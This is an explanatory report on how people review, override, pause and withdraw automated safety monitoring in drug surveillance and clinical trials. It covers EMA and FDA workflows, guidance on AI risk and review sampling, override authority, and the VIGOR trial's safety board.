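# Human Override of Automated Safety Monitoring in Drug Surveillance and Clinical Trials

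## Automated safety monitoring and the ways people intervene in it

Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment and prevention of harm from medicines. It starts in clinical trials and continues for as long as a drug is on sale, because a trial of a few thousand people will usually miss a reaction that affects one patient in twenty thousand. Once a drug is on the market, regulators and companies depend heavily on case reports, formally called individual case safety reports (ICSRs). Each describes a suspected side effect in a single patient.

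EudraVigilance, the European Union database run by the European Medicines Agency (EMA), received 1,765,581 reports on marketed medicines in 2025, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). These covered about 1.13 million separate cases, because each follow-up counts as a separate report. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was handling roughly 6 million reports a year, on products from vaccines to animal food, when it began merging seven databases into one in March 2026. Software now does much of the sorting, and people correct it at particular points.

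### One case report, from intake to the product leaflet

Suppose a hospital pharmacist reports that a 68-year-old man developed jaundice three weeks after starting a new blood-pressure tablet. According to *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), such a report goes through collection, triage, data entry, quality review and medical assessment, in that order, and then goes to other safety databases. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) brought together regulators, companies and academics to write this guidance.

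At intake, staff or software check that the report includes at least a patient, a reporter, a suspect drug and an event. Triage then sorts it by urgency. The man's case is serious because he went into hospital. In the EU, the company has 15 days to send a serious case to EudraVigilance and 90 days to send a non-serious one. Coding converts the pharmacist's words into a standard term from MedDRA, the medical dictionary that regulators share, and the brand name into an active substance. The later statistics count these codes, so a case coded under the wrong term is missing from the count for the correct one.

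The next step is to check for duplicates, since the man's family doctor and the company may also have reported his jaundice. Software compares records on details such as age, dates, drug and event, and proposes likely matches. EMA assessed 202,820 suspected duplicate pairs in 2025. If duplicates aren't merged, the same patient is counted twice, while merging reports about different patients leaves one of them out of the count.

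The case then becomes part of the data used in disproportionality analysis, which tests whether an event appears more often in reports on one drug than in reports on the other drugs in the database. If jaundice is unusually common among reports on the new tablet, the software flags it. In 2025, EMA and the national agencies worked from 14,555 screening outputs covering 2,799 substances, and just over half were monthly.

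A flag is only an automated output indicating that something may need attention. Press coverage, a coding error or the disease that the drug treats can produce one. A flag becomes a safety signal when a person has assessed it and judged that it warrants investigation. EMA's *Signal management* points out that even then, the patient's illness or another medicine could be the cause rather than the drug. Agencies also use the looser term "potential signals". The FDA's quarterly list, *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, warns that a drug's appearance on it means only that the agency is evaluating a possible risk.

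In 2025, EMA closed most potential signals at this stage. Its staff reviewed 1,201 in detail, 68% of them from screening EudraVigilance and most of the others from the scientific literature. They closed 894 without validating them, were still monitoring or working on 274 at the end of the year, and sent 33 to the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), the EU's expert body on drug safety. National agencies sent another 27. Of the 60 signals that PRAC assessed, 26 led to new wording in the product information and 21 were still open at the end of the year. One, about elderly people being hospitalised after receiving a live chikungunya vaccine, led to a formal EU-wide review, known as a referral.

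Dismissal is therefore the ordinary result of human review, and a high dismissal rate doesn't by itself mean that reviewers are careless or the screen is bad. The figures don't show how many of the 894 closures were right. The 1,201 also excludes any drug-event pair that a reviewer passed over on the first look at a screening output.

### Trial data, from the site to the sponsor

Reports on marketed drugs do not include a reliable count of the people who took the drug. A trial has that count, and a randomised trial also has a comparison group, so harm can show up as a difference between treatment arms. But most of the people running a blinded trial cannot see which arm each patient is in, so the safety workflow needs a way to detect such differences despite the blinding.

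Doctors and nurses at each site enter visits, laboratory results and adverse events into an electronic form. Automatic checks flag impossible values, such as a potassium reading of 45 entered instead of 4.5. When a patient has a serious adverse event, the site's investigator tells the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial), usually within 24 hours. The sponsor judges whether the drug might have caused the event and whether the event was a known effect. Suspected reactions that are serious and unexpected go to regulators as case reports. EudraVigilance has a separate module for these reports. In 2025, companies and sponsors sent it 169,724 reports on 49,167 cases.

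A central team pools the data from all trial sites and looks for sites that differ from the rest. A site that reported no adverse events in forty patients would stand out if other sites averaged two per patient, and the flag might lead to a phone call, a visit or an audit.

Large trials and risky ones usually also have a data monitoring committee, an independent group of clinicians and at least one statistician. A statistician outside the sponsor's trial team prepares tables by treatment arm, and the committee reviews them in closed session. It may compare the results with a stopping boundary, a preset statistical limit beyond which the recommendation is to stop the trial. The committee then advises the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial. The sponsor makes the decision and informs regulators, ethics committees and trial sites.

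Two human judgements stand between the calculation and its effect on patients, because the committee can depart from the boundary and the sponsor can depart from the committee's advice. The committee and the sponsor also have different information. A sponsor's physician who dismisses ten scattered liver abnormalities as background noise may have no way of knowing that nine of them are in the treatment arm. The committee can see that split but may not know that one site's laboratory has been mislabelling samples.

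### What kind of software does the work

Fixed statistical rules are the oldest kind of automated monitoring, and people write both the formula and the threshold. These rules rank drug-event pairs for review, check reports for missing fields and calculate stopping boundaries. According to CIOMS, disproportionality analysis was first used in triage rules for large report collections in the late 1990s. A reviewer who disagrees with a rule's result can at least recalculate it by hand.

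Classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled. They flag possible duplicate reports, code drug names and sort incoming reports by priority. Classifiers for coding and duplicate detection are in routine use in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database, and the Swedish Medical Products Agency routinely uses one for triage.

Large language models, which generate text and can take on a new task from a written instruction, are used to extract facts from narratives, summarise and translate them, and draft follow-up letters. At the end of 2025 CIOMS still described generative uses in pharmacovigilance as early. Older classifiers are also still in use. In *Does generative AI mean the “end of history” for pharmacovigilance automation?*, FDA scientists Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the two on about 800 annotated FDA reports, training a small model called BioBERT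 on 80% of them and testing on the rest. BioBERT scored 0.54 on F1, which combines the share of relevant concepts a model finds with the share of its findings that are correct. Llama-4, a general model working from a prompt alone, scored 0.42. Wu, Xu and colleagues offer this as an illustration, and a 2025 model without any task training is a poor guide to the performance of the best models of late 2026. The type of error seems more informative than the scores, because Llama-4 often gave the wrong position in the text for what it had extracted, and a reviewer needs that position to trace a coded event back to the pharmacist's own words.

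Agents are language models that carry out a task in several steps and call other tools, such as a dictionary or a duplicate checker. Their visible role so far is taking in and processing documents. ThinkTrends, a software vendor, states that its agentic document platform is part of the FDA's new system, and Deswal (2026), in *ThinkTrends’ Agentic AI Goes Live At FDA*, reported in April that it was processing adverse event reports at scale. Wu and colleagues favour the agent design because each tool call can leave a log entry for someone to inspect.

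People still have to judge whether the drug caused the man's jaundice. In a pilot on one case series, Wu and colleagues found that a language model too readily classed ambiguous cases as assessable when human reviewers thought no reliable judgement was possible. Wu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which human adjudicators fully agreed on a yes-or-no causality classification in only about 61% of cases, so anyone evaluating an override of this kind will often lack an agreed right answer.

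### Dismissing a flag and raising a missed concern

An override is a human decision that replaces an automated output. A reviewer may dismiss a flag, for example because 11 of the 14 jaundice reports behind it concern patients who were also taking an antibiotic known to damage the liver. A reviewer may also raise a concern that the system missed. For example, she might open an assessment after two reports of bone-marrow failure for a rarely used drug, even though the system only flags drug-event pairs with at least three reports. EMA routinely makes this second kind of override. It keeps a list of designated medical events, which are serious conditions that medicines often cause, and EMA and the national agencies give reports of them special attention regardless of the statistics.

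A wrongly dismissed flag still leaves a record of the date, the reviewer and, in a decent system, the reason. New reports can reopen the flag, and an auditor can ask a second reviewer to check a sample of closed flags.

A harm that the software misses may never show up in override records. If a classifier sorts 10,000 reports, sets 6,000 aside as non-serious and is wrong about 0.5% of those, 30 serious cases become machine-cleared reports, which the system has processed without a person reading them. They are in no queue, and the number of overrides is the same whether there are 30 such cases or none. To find them, someone has to read a sample of the 6,000 or search sources that the software doesn't cover. Roughly a third of EMA's potential signals in 2025 came from outside EudraVigilance screening, which is a good reason to keep those other sources, though it doesn't prove that the screening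 would have missed those signals.

The harm from a miss varies widely. CIOMS contrasts an undetected duplicate report in a very large database, which has little or no consequence for patients, with late detection of a very serious signal for a drug that huge numbers of people are taking.

### Redirecting, pausing and withdrawing the system

These interventions change the system itself, and so they affect cases that nobody has seen yet.

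People redirect a system when they change what it looks for or how it ranks its findings. EMA did this when it changed the weighting in its duplicate-detection algorithm. The number of master reports, which staff create by merging duplicates, rose from 52,661 in 2024 to 106,666 in 2025. EMA attributes the rise partly to the new weighting and partly to clearing small clusters of Canadian duplicates. But the 2023 figure was 105,033, so 2024 may simply have been a low year.

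Pausing means suspending the automated system, usually because it has gone wrong. If a classifier starts to miss hospital admissions, CIOMS suggests that people review every case it has labelled non-serious until they understand the fault. This requires enough staff to keep up with incoming reports. If the classifier had been clearing 400 reports a day and the team can read only 250, 1,500 reports will be unread after ten working days.

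Pausing a monitor differs from pausing a trial. While a monitor is off, patients keep taking the drug, so somebody has to watch them by other means. Pausing a trial stops enrolment or dosing, but monitoring has to continue because people who have already had the drug can still come to harm. Different people also have the authority to make these decisions. A data manager may be able to switch off a faulty site check, but the sponsor or a regulator decides whether to halt treatment, often on the committee's advice.

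Withdrawal is permanent. CIOMS mentions decommissioning a system when repair looks ineffective or too costly, and says the organisation should then consider alternatives. The EU recently made a comparable decision about a duty on companies, ending a pilot that had required them since February 2018 to screen EudraVigilance for signals on selected substances. By December 2025, companies had sent in 61 standalone notifications, of which regulators considered 13 valid and confirmed one.

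### In the loop, on the loop, in command

CIOMS describes human oversight of a system with three terms from the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle, as when a pharmacist confirms each proposed merger of duplicate reports. A human on the loop can intervene in the system's design and monitors its operation. For example, the software might code every report while a reviewer checks 200 of them a week. A human in command oversees the system's overall activity and decides whether, when and how to use it, as when a head of drug safety rules that no classifier may clear a report about a child.

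CIOMS cautions that sources define these roles differently, and one system can involve all three. Dismissing a flag is typically the job of someone in the loop. Redirecting tends to fall to someone on the loop, and pausing or withdrawing to someone in command. Raising a missed concern is harder to assign to one role. Someone who helps decide every flag can still never see a report that the software set aside, so having a human in the loop doesn't protect against misses unless the loop includes some of the reports the software cleared. CIOMS asks for a risk assessment, with measures to reduce the risk, wherever a major or supporting process has nobody in or on the loop.

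## Deciding which outputs a person must review

Before a monitoring system goes live, the person in charge of it has to decide which outputs reviewers will read before they take effect, which ones they will only sample, and which ones nobody will read. Otherwise, reviewers end up reading whatever they have time for.

### How much depends on the model

The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) sets out a seven-step method for companies whose AI produces information for decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. In the first three steps, the company rates the risk. In the other four, it plans its tests, runs them, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate. The FDA expects stricter work where the risk is higher.

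The company first writes down the question of interest, which is the exact decision the model is supposed to inform. It then describes the context of use, which covers what the model produces, what staff will do with it, and what other evidence they will have on the same question. Next, it separately rates model influence, which is the weight of the model's output compared with the other evidence, and decision consequence, which is the severity and likelihood of harm from a wrong answer. The risk rises with either rating.

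The FDA works through two hypothetical cases. In one, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, and in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The sponsor now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants from their baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and to send them home. The model alone determines who leaves, so its influence is high. A participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction where nobody can treat it, so the consequence of an error is also high. The overall risk is therefore high.

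In the other case, a camera system checks the fill level of every vial of Drug B, an injectable drug. A wrong volume could lead to dosing errors, so the consequence is again high. But staff also measure the volume in a sample from each batch before release, which lowers the model's influence, so the FDA rates the overall risk as medium.

The independent measurement makes the difference here, even if the camera is no more accurate than the trial model. The FDA also tells companies to rate decision consequence from the question alone, regardless of how they will use the model. A company therefore can't argue that a wrong answer is harmless because a physician will check it. The check can lower the model's influence, but only to the extent that it brings in other evidence. If a physician in the Drug A trial saw only the model's risk score before approving each discharge, the model's influence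 would be nearly as high as it would be without the physician's review.

The FDA wants oversight to be in proportion to the risk, but it lets the company decide which outputs a person must review. For marketed drugs, there may be no outside check on the company's risk rating. Companies generally keep their procedures for these decisions in their own files and show them to the FDA on request, for example during an inspection.

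The FDA's guidance excludes AI that only makes internal work more efficient and has no effect on patient safety, so it probably wouldn't apply to software that assigns French reports to French-speaking staff. It would cover software that determines which reports staff never see, because the FDA lists identifying and processing side-effect information on marketed drugs among the intended uses.

### When nobody reads the output

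Under the CIOMS rule, an organisation must justify leaving people out of a process with a risk assessment. The assessment covers the technology, the tool's place in the process, the likelihood and impact of an error, and how easily someone would detect the error. CIOMS counts public health emergencies, new substances and clinical trial cases as high-risk. It is also wary of generative models, because their output varies and an invented detail can look convincing to a reviewer.

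When deciding which outputs a person must review, it is easy to give too little weight to whether anyone would notice an error later. Suppose one tool puts the wrong country on 2% of reports and another wrongly clears 0.2% of them as non-serious. The country error is ten times as common, but the next person to open the report will probably spot it, while nobody may ever open a report that was wrongly cleared.

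CIOMS describes an approach in which people check a high proportion of outputs at first, then gradually fewer if the system does well on indicators the organisation chose beforehand. One drug company and its contractor introduced AI translation of foreign case reports in 2021, with a human translator checking every report. By 2025, fewer than 10% of the translations needed correcting, and the team was considering checking only a sample, with the sample size varying by language.

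The correction rate alone is weak evidence for switching from full review to sampling, because it counts a missing comma and a missing "not" equally, though only the missing "not" could reverse the meaning of a report. A better rule specifies which errors matter and when full review resumes. For example, the team might switch to a 10% sample after 5,000 consecutive translations with no error in the drug, the event or the outcome, and return to full review as soon as it found one. When developers modify a system, CIOMS wants reviewers to prioritize outputs that the change affects.

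### Before, in case of doubt, or afterwards

In the earlier example, a classifier sets aside 6,000 of 10,000 reports as non-serious and is wrong about 30 of them. Reading a report is assumed to take five minutes, and a reviewer who reads a misclassified report is assumed to notice the error nine times in ten. The organisation could have people read all 6,000 reports before the classification takes effect. It could have them read only the 600 with the least certain classifications, assumed here to include 18 of the 30 errors. Or it could let every classification take effect and have people read a random 300 afterwards.

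| Arrangement | Reports read | Hours | Errors found | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review before the output takes effect | 6,000 | 500 | 27 | 3 |
| Review of uncertain cases only | 600 | 50 | about 16 | about 14 |
| Sampling afterwards | 300 | 25 | about 1 | about 29 |

Reviewing every report finds the most errors but takes twenty times as much work as reviewing the sample. Reviewers must also stay alert through 200 reports for each error, so assuming they catch nine in ten may be optimistic. Automation can still save time when people review everything. In a pilot that CIOMS describes, a language model filled in the fields of a case report and people checked all of them. They corrected an average of 2.4 out of 69.4 data points per case, and the work took about 39% less time than it did by hand, saving roughly 20 minutes per case. Only four people took part in the timing comparison,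 so the time saved is a rough estimate.

Reviewing only the uncertain cases takes little time, but it works only if the classifier makes most of its mistakes when its confidence is low. In the example, the classifier makes 12 errors with high confidence, and reviewers will miss them because they never see those reports. CIOMS mentions running a second, independent model in parallel, and people could then read the reports on which the two models disagree. This helps if the models fail on different reports, but two models that learned from the same past decisions may well make the same mistakes.

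Sampling measures the error rate but corrects few errors. In the example, the reviewers have about a one in four chance of finding no errors. But if a fault made the classifier wrong on 5% of the reports it cleared, the same sample would contain about 15 errors and the team would notice immediately. Sampling therefore suits tasks in which a single error does little harm and the main worry is a breakdown. A weekly sample also leaves time to submit a misclassified serious case within the EU's 15-day deadline, while a quarterly audit doesn't.

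### Duplicates, seriousness and causality

One regulatory agency in CIOMS's collection of examples receives about 8,000 new reports a day and has screened more than 30 million older ones for duplicates. At two minutes each, reading the new reports would take 267 hours a day, so people can't review them all before software processes them. The software groups reports that seem to describe the same case, picks the most representative report in each group and marks the rest as duplicates.

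Medical reviewers can check these groups when they study a series of cases, so the model's influence there is modest. Its influence would be much greater in disproportionality analysis, because the marked reports would drop out of the count without anyone looking at them. CIOMS reported at the end of 2025 that the agency had not yet worked out the risks of this statistical use and had no solid quality plan, though it intended to run periodic audits. The justification for leaving out human review was therefore incomplete under CIOMS's rule.

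Checking a sample is the sensible default for duplicates, provided that each type of product is sampled separately. An early version of the agency's algorithm found 77% of the known duplicate pairs in a set of vaccine reports but only 13% in a set of reports on biologics, although nearly all the pairs it proposed were correct. Later versions did much better, but an overall average could still hide a gap like this. A person should, however, confirm every merger that would remove a flag before the merger takes effect. For example, if the system needs three reports to flag a drug-event pair and has only three, merging two of them would remove the flag.

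For a seriousness classifier, the question of interest is which reports can go forward without human review. The model has almost total influence over how an unopened report is handled, because no other evidence is considered. The consequence of a wrong classification depends on the drug. Delaying a report about a painkiller that has been on sale for thirty years will rarely change anything, but a report about a drug launched last month could be the first sign that it causes liver failure.

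A single arrangement for the whole classifier is therefore too coarse. The organisation could require a person to read every report classified as non-serious that concerns a new substance or contains the words "died" or "hospital". A simple text search can find those words without relying on the classifier. Suppose that this covers 900 of the 6,000 reports. Reviewers would then read the tenth of the remaining 5,100 about which the classifier was least certain, plus a random 200 of the rest. They would read 1,610 reports in total, which would take about 134 hours, a little over a quarter of the time needed to read everything, and would give the closest attention to the drugs about which least is known.

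CIOMS describes a company's AI model for causality assessment, trained on 50,000 cases assessed by medical experts. On 20,000 further cases, the model identified 90% of the drug-event pairs that the experts had attributed to the drug, and about 78% of the pairs it attributed to the drug matched the experts' assessment. Without human review, it would record about 100 of every 1,000 pairs that experts would have linked to the drug as unrelated. The causality assessment helps determine whether a company must report a case quickly, so some of those cases might reach regulators late or not at all. The developers limited the work to solicited reports (those gathered through organised programmes such as patient support) on marketed drugs, because they judged the risk there to be lower.

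Having a person review only the cases a model marks as uncertain is poorly suited to causality assessment. The language model that Wu and colleagues piloted was overconfident in ambiguous cases, so it could fail to flag the ones a person should review. Audits of sampled outputs are hard to interpret because auditors may disagree with each other as well as with the model. The remaining option is review before the output takes effect, in which the model organises the evidence and a physician makes the judgement.

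### Which tasks are "computable"

Wu and colleagues offer a more general explanation of why results differ across these tasks. They call a task computable if people can break it into explicit steps that an auditor could follow. Each step needs defined inputs and outputs and a precise description of the processing, and there must be a reliable, repeatable way to judge whether the output is good.

Checking whether a report names a patient, a reporter, a drug and an event easily meets these conditions, and finding duplicates mostly does too. Wu and colleagues add that safety reviewers have adopted duplicate detection more readily than other tools because it works much as they do and they can easily try it out. Causality assessment meets the conditions poorly. The physician considers the timing, what happened when the patient took the drug again, other possible causes and the drug's mechanism,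 and how much each matters depends on the drug and the event. Nobody has yet written this reasoning down in a form that a computer could follow from beginning to end.

Between these extremes, computability is a matter of degree. Wu and colleagues say it depends on how standardised the inputs are, how easily someone can verify the output, how much clinical judgement is involved, and how much error the process can tolerate, including the regulatory consequences of a mistake. But a task can be quite computable even when mistakes have serious consequences. The criteria for a serious case are fairly explicit, for example, yet missing a single one can matter a great deal. It seems better to leave consequences out of computability and use it only to judge whether anyone could tell that an output was wrong, then use the FDA's matrix to judge how much the error would matter.

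The first argument for wider automation is volume, which is decisive for duplicates because nobody can read 8,000 reports a day. Experts are also an unreliable standard. They often disagree about causality, so compulsory human review may replace consistent machine errors with inconsistent human ones. Confirming easy cases also leaves physicians less time for hard ones. CIOMS says that experts ideally shouldn't do work that a machine can do well.

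But the experts' disagreement also leaves the developer with no agreed standard for showing that the model is good enough. Scoring the model against the experts' past verdicts, as the company above did, measures how well it imitates them. A more convincing test would use facts that emerged later. Investigators could take side effects that regulators eventually added to product information, run the old case reports through both processes, and see which would have raised the concern sooner. If the model did so across many drugs, there would be a strong case for reviewing its output less, even if no one could write down its reasoning step by step.

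Wu and colleagues also argue that a causality assessment has to convince people, and that only people can judge whether it is trustworthy. This part of their case is weaker, because it supports having people decide whether to accept a method, not having them read every case it handles. They concede that parts of their argument depend on present conditions and the boundary between assistance and autonomous action may move as models and tests improve. Their direct evidence of overconfidence comes from one model and one series of cases, and models are improving quickly. For now, the lack of a good test seems a better reason to keep physicians in the loop than any fixed limit on what the models can do.

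### What binds a company and what only guides it

The ordinary duties of drug safety apply to everyone, whatever software they use, according to both FDA guidance and CIOMS. If a classifier marks a hospital admission as non-serious and the report reaches the regulator late as a result, the company has still missed its deadline.

Most of the documents specifically about AI in medicines are advisory. The FDA's January 2025 guidance is still a draft, according to the agency's page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* and an October 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies*. Even the final version will not bind companies, which may use another approach if it satisfies the law. It is hard to say when a final version might appear. In *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, Bilodeau (2026) reported in July that the departures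 of the commissioner and the chief AI officer had left the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain. The FDA (2026) now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", following an executive order, so searches for the current text may need the new term.

In January 2026 the FDA and EMA issued ten joint principles. The FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* presents them as principles that companies "can consider". They include human-centric design, a risk-based approach, a clear context of use and management of the system throughout its life. EMA's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026) calls them a common reference point. EMA and the national agencies are planning a roadmap for further guidance.

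EMA's reflection paper of September 2024 is also guidance, and the CIOMS report that summarises it is expert consensus with no legal force. According to CIOMS, EMA singles out uses with "high patient risk", where the system affects patient safety, and uses with "high regulatory impact", where it substantially affects a regulator's decision. A tool can belong to only one of these groups. For example, software that sends trial participants home early puts patients at risk immediately, while a faulty summary of 500 case reports may cause harm by misleading a committee.

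### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues explain in *Beyond Automation* (2026) that overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, and, where necessary, disregard or reverse that output or interrupt the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

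Article 14 requires human oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. It doesn't require a person to read every output. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, a case study of software that reads prostate scans, illustrates one way to meet the requirement. The software rules out disease only under conservative conditions and sends uncertain scans to a radiologist. Users can override any result and record why.

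The Act does not automatically class drug-safety software as high-risk. The two main routes to that label are through products that existing EU safety law covers, such as medical devices, and through a list of sensitive uses, such as recruiting staff. Screening case reports is not on the list. A duplicate checker would therefore probably avoid the high-risk duties, while software that advises a doctor to change a patient's dose may count as a medical device and fall under them. CIOMS recommends judging each system separately, with legal advice where needed.

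The high-risk duties, including Article 14, don't apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Compliance plans that still give August 2026 are out of date.

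### A stricter rule in drug manufacturing

In April 2026 the FDA took a harder line, telling a drug manufacturer in a warning letter that an authorised member of its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". According to Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts* (2026), the firm had used AI to write product specifications, manufacturing procedures and control records. When investigators found gaps in its process validation, company representatives allegedly said they hadn't known of the requirements because the AI had not flagged them.

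The letter is based on manufacturing-quality law, which requires every drug factory to have a quality unit responsible for its products. It doesn't govern the screening of case reports, so a drug-safety department can't cite it as a requirement to read every report that software has cleared.

Even for factories, it is unclear how much output the rule requires people to review. The National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) objects that reviewing "any output" could remove the efficiency that makes AI worth using, and suggests that the amount of review might fall as a tool proves reliable. Until the FDA clarifies this, quality staff who may be held responsible for violations have little reason to review less. A literal reading of the sentence is also hard to reconcile with the FDA's own vial example, in which a camera checks every vial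 and staff measure only a sample. The agency may have meant documents and recommendations rather than every machine measurement, but it hasn't said so. The letter does suggest that an inspector would be unlikely to accept a drug-safety department's explanation that it missed a serious case because the software never flagged it.

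## Who may override, and what they need in order to do it

A person who reads an output also needs the power to act on it. In drug safety, companies, committees and public authorities share that power. A safety physician can usually dismiss a flag on her own, but only the company or a public authority can take the drug off the market.

### Who decides and who advises

Every company that sells a medicine in the EU must have a qualified person for pharmacovigilance, who is responsible for the company's safety system and is the regulators' contact at any hour. PRAC, the EU's drug safety committee, appoints one of its members as rapporteur to lead the work on a drug. Entries in the table apply to the EU unless they name the US.

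| Who | Can decide alone | Can only advise on | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's qualified person | Whatever company procedures allow, usually opening an assessment | New warnings, withdrawal of the drug | Company management |
| PRAC rapporteur | Whether to confirm a signal that an agency has validated | What PRAC should recommend | PRAC |
| PRAC | Which signals to assess, what to ask the company | New warnings, suspension of the drug | EMA's medicines committee or the national agencies' coordination group, then the European Commission |
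| Trial investigator | Stopping one patient's treatment, breaking the blind in an emergency | Changes to the whole trial | On one patient's immediate safety, nobody; on the trial, the sponsor |
| Data monitoring committee | Extra meetings and analyses, within its charter | Continuing, changing or stopping the trial | Sponsor |
| Sponsor | Stopping or pausing the trial | Restarting after a safety halt | Regulator |
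| Ethics committee | In the US, suspending its approval of the research | In the EU, much depends on national law | In the US, no hospital official can reinstate the approval |
| Regulator | Halting a trial, restricting a drug | EU-wide action, if it is a national agency | Courts; for EU-wide action, the Commission |

The qualified person's responsibility can easily exceed her power. EU rules require the company to give her enough authority to influence the safety system, but they don't list the decisions she can make against management's wishes. Company procedures determine whether she can lower a screening threshold or reopen a flag that a product team has closed.

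PRAC has more influence than its advisory role suggests. When it makes a recommendation after a formal review, the body that receives it must explain the scientific grounds for any disagreement. A sponsor that rejects a data monitoring committee's advice may not have to justify its decision publicly unless a regulator asks.

Much of this law makes it easier to protect patients than to lift the protection. Under the EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, a sponsor can immediately halt a trial for safety reasons and tell the authorities afterwards, but it needs their authorisation to restart it. An investigator can depart from the protocol to remove an immediate hazard without waiting for the ethics committee's approval.

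The EU applies similar logic to causality. Suppose an investigator thinks the trial drug may have caused a patient's liver failure, and the sponsor's physician disagrees. The sponsor can't downgrade the investigator's assessment and must send regulators both opinions. A sponsor's causality model therefore can't dismiss the investigator's suspicion either. In the US, the sponsor's judgement determines whether the case needs an expedited report, so a faulty model could do more damage there.

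### What a person needs before she can use the power

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for checking whether an overseer can do the job. It separates noticing a problem from acting on it. To notice a problem, people need to get the relevant information in time, spot what matters in it and interpret it correctly. To act, they need authority, skill, willingness, an accurate understanding of the situation and coordination with colleagues. The intervention also has to be feasible, which depends on its cost, the effort it takes and the harm it might do.

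The researchers tried a template based on this framework in four settings, including automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In a hiring example, the template exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. The template is useful for finding gaps in a plan, but the researchers didn't measure whether oversight prevented harm.

The easiest remedy for that kind of gap is to put override powers in writing. A procedure might allow the safety physician on duty to reopen any closed flag, lower a threshold for up to 30 days and suspend a classifier until the next working day. It should also name the physician's deputy and the person who hears disagreements. A general statement such as "The safety team oversees the system" specifies none of these details.

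The person overriding the software also needs the source data. A software summary might report that a patient's jaundice cleared after he stopped his blood-pressure tablet, but omit that he stopped an antibiotic the same day, which is recorded in the hospital letter. Someone who has only the summary can't detect the omission. Similarly, a data monitoring committee needs data by treatment arm that is recent enough to act on, and access to the underlying patient records.

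Competence is harder to specify. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, observed that the draft EU AI Act didn't say which qualifications overseers needed, and the final Act doesn't either. A causality reviewer needs clinical knowledge and some knowledge of how the model fails, but routine use of the model may erode her clinical knowledge. Gaube and colleagues cite an observational study by Budzyń and colleagues that raised this concern about doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies. A department could have each reviewer assess a few cases a month without the model, both to practice her skills and to check whether they are declining.

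Reviewers need enough time to assess each flag. Forty-five flags a day at twelve minutes each take nine hours, so a reviewer with a seven-hour day will either fall behind or stop reading properly. Targets can make this worse. If accepting an output takes one click and overriding it requires a 40-minute form, a manager who counts closed cases per hour gives reviewers a reason to agree with the software.

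A company's safety physician can be only partly independent of its commercial interests, because the company pays her salary. But the company can keep her bonus separate from the drug's sales and have her report to someone outside the product team. Laux proposes that overseers decide in groups and serve limited terms, so that one person's bad incentives do less damage. He takes these ideas from democratic theory and intends them mainly for public institutions. They are reasonable, but he hasn't tested them on drug-safety teams.

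When a vendor runs the software, the person with authority to override it may not have the controls. The company remains responsible for safety work that it contracts out, so its contract should let its own staff change a threshold, reverse an output, return to an earlier version, export the data and see the logs without waiting for the vendor's help desk. The vendor should give notice before it changes the model. Staff should test the controls before launch, preferably outside office hours, to confirm that they can suspend the system when the vendor's administrator is unavailable.

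The evidence for these conditions is uneven. Decades of research on automation support the concerns about attention, time pressure and loss of skill, though little of it comes from drug safety. The case for written powers and working controls rests mostly on logic, since a reviewer can't use a permission she doesn't have. But even a reviewer with every permission may perform badly. Laux cites a survey in which Ben Green concluded that people mostly can't carry out the oversight tasks that policies assign them. Laux adds that researchers still disagree about the evidence on some of the biases involved.

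### The safety board of the VIGOR trial

In 1999, Merck began the VIGOR trial, which involved no AI, to find out whether its painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) caused less stomach and bowel damage than an older drug, naproxen. According to *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman, 2021), the trial enrolled 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis and excluded anyone who needed low-dose aspirin for their heart. Merck appointed a five-member safety board that included rheumatologists, gastroenterologists and a biostatistician, but no cardiologist.

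National Public Radio (NPR) obtained Merck documents, and its *Timeline* (2007) quotes the board's minutes. At its first meeting, in October 1999, the board saw fewer ulcers and less bleeding with rofecoxib. By 1 November, 79 of about 4,000 patients on rofecoxib had had serious heart problems or died, compared with 41 on naproxen. The board wrote in the minutes of its November meeting that "while the trends are disconcerting, the numbers of events are small." It voted to continue the trial and to meet again in a month.

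Only about 2% of patients in one arm and 1% in the other were affected, but the difference was already hard to attribute to chance. If the two drugs had carried equal risk, a split at least this uneven among 120 affected patients would have occurred less than once in a thousand trials. A board that looks repeatedly at many outcomes should discount such a figure somewhat. In December, the board learned that the risk of serious heart problems and death was still twice as high with rofecoxib. It voted again to continue, and asked Merck for a plan to analyse the cardiovascular results before the trial ended.

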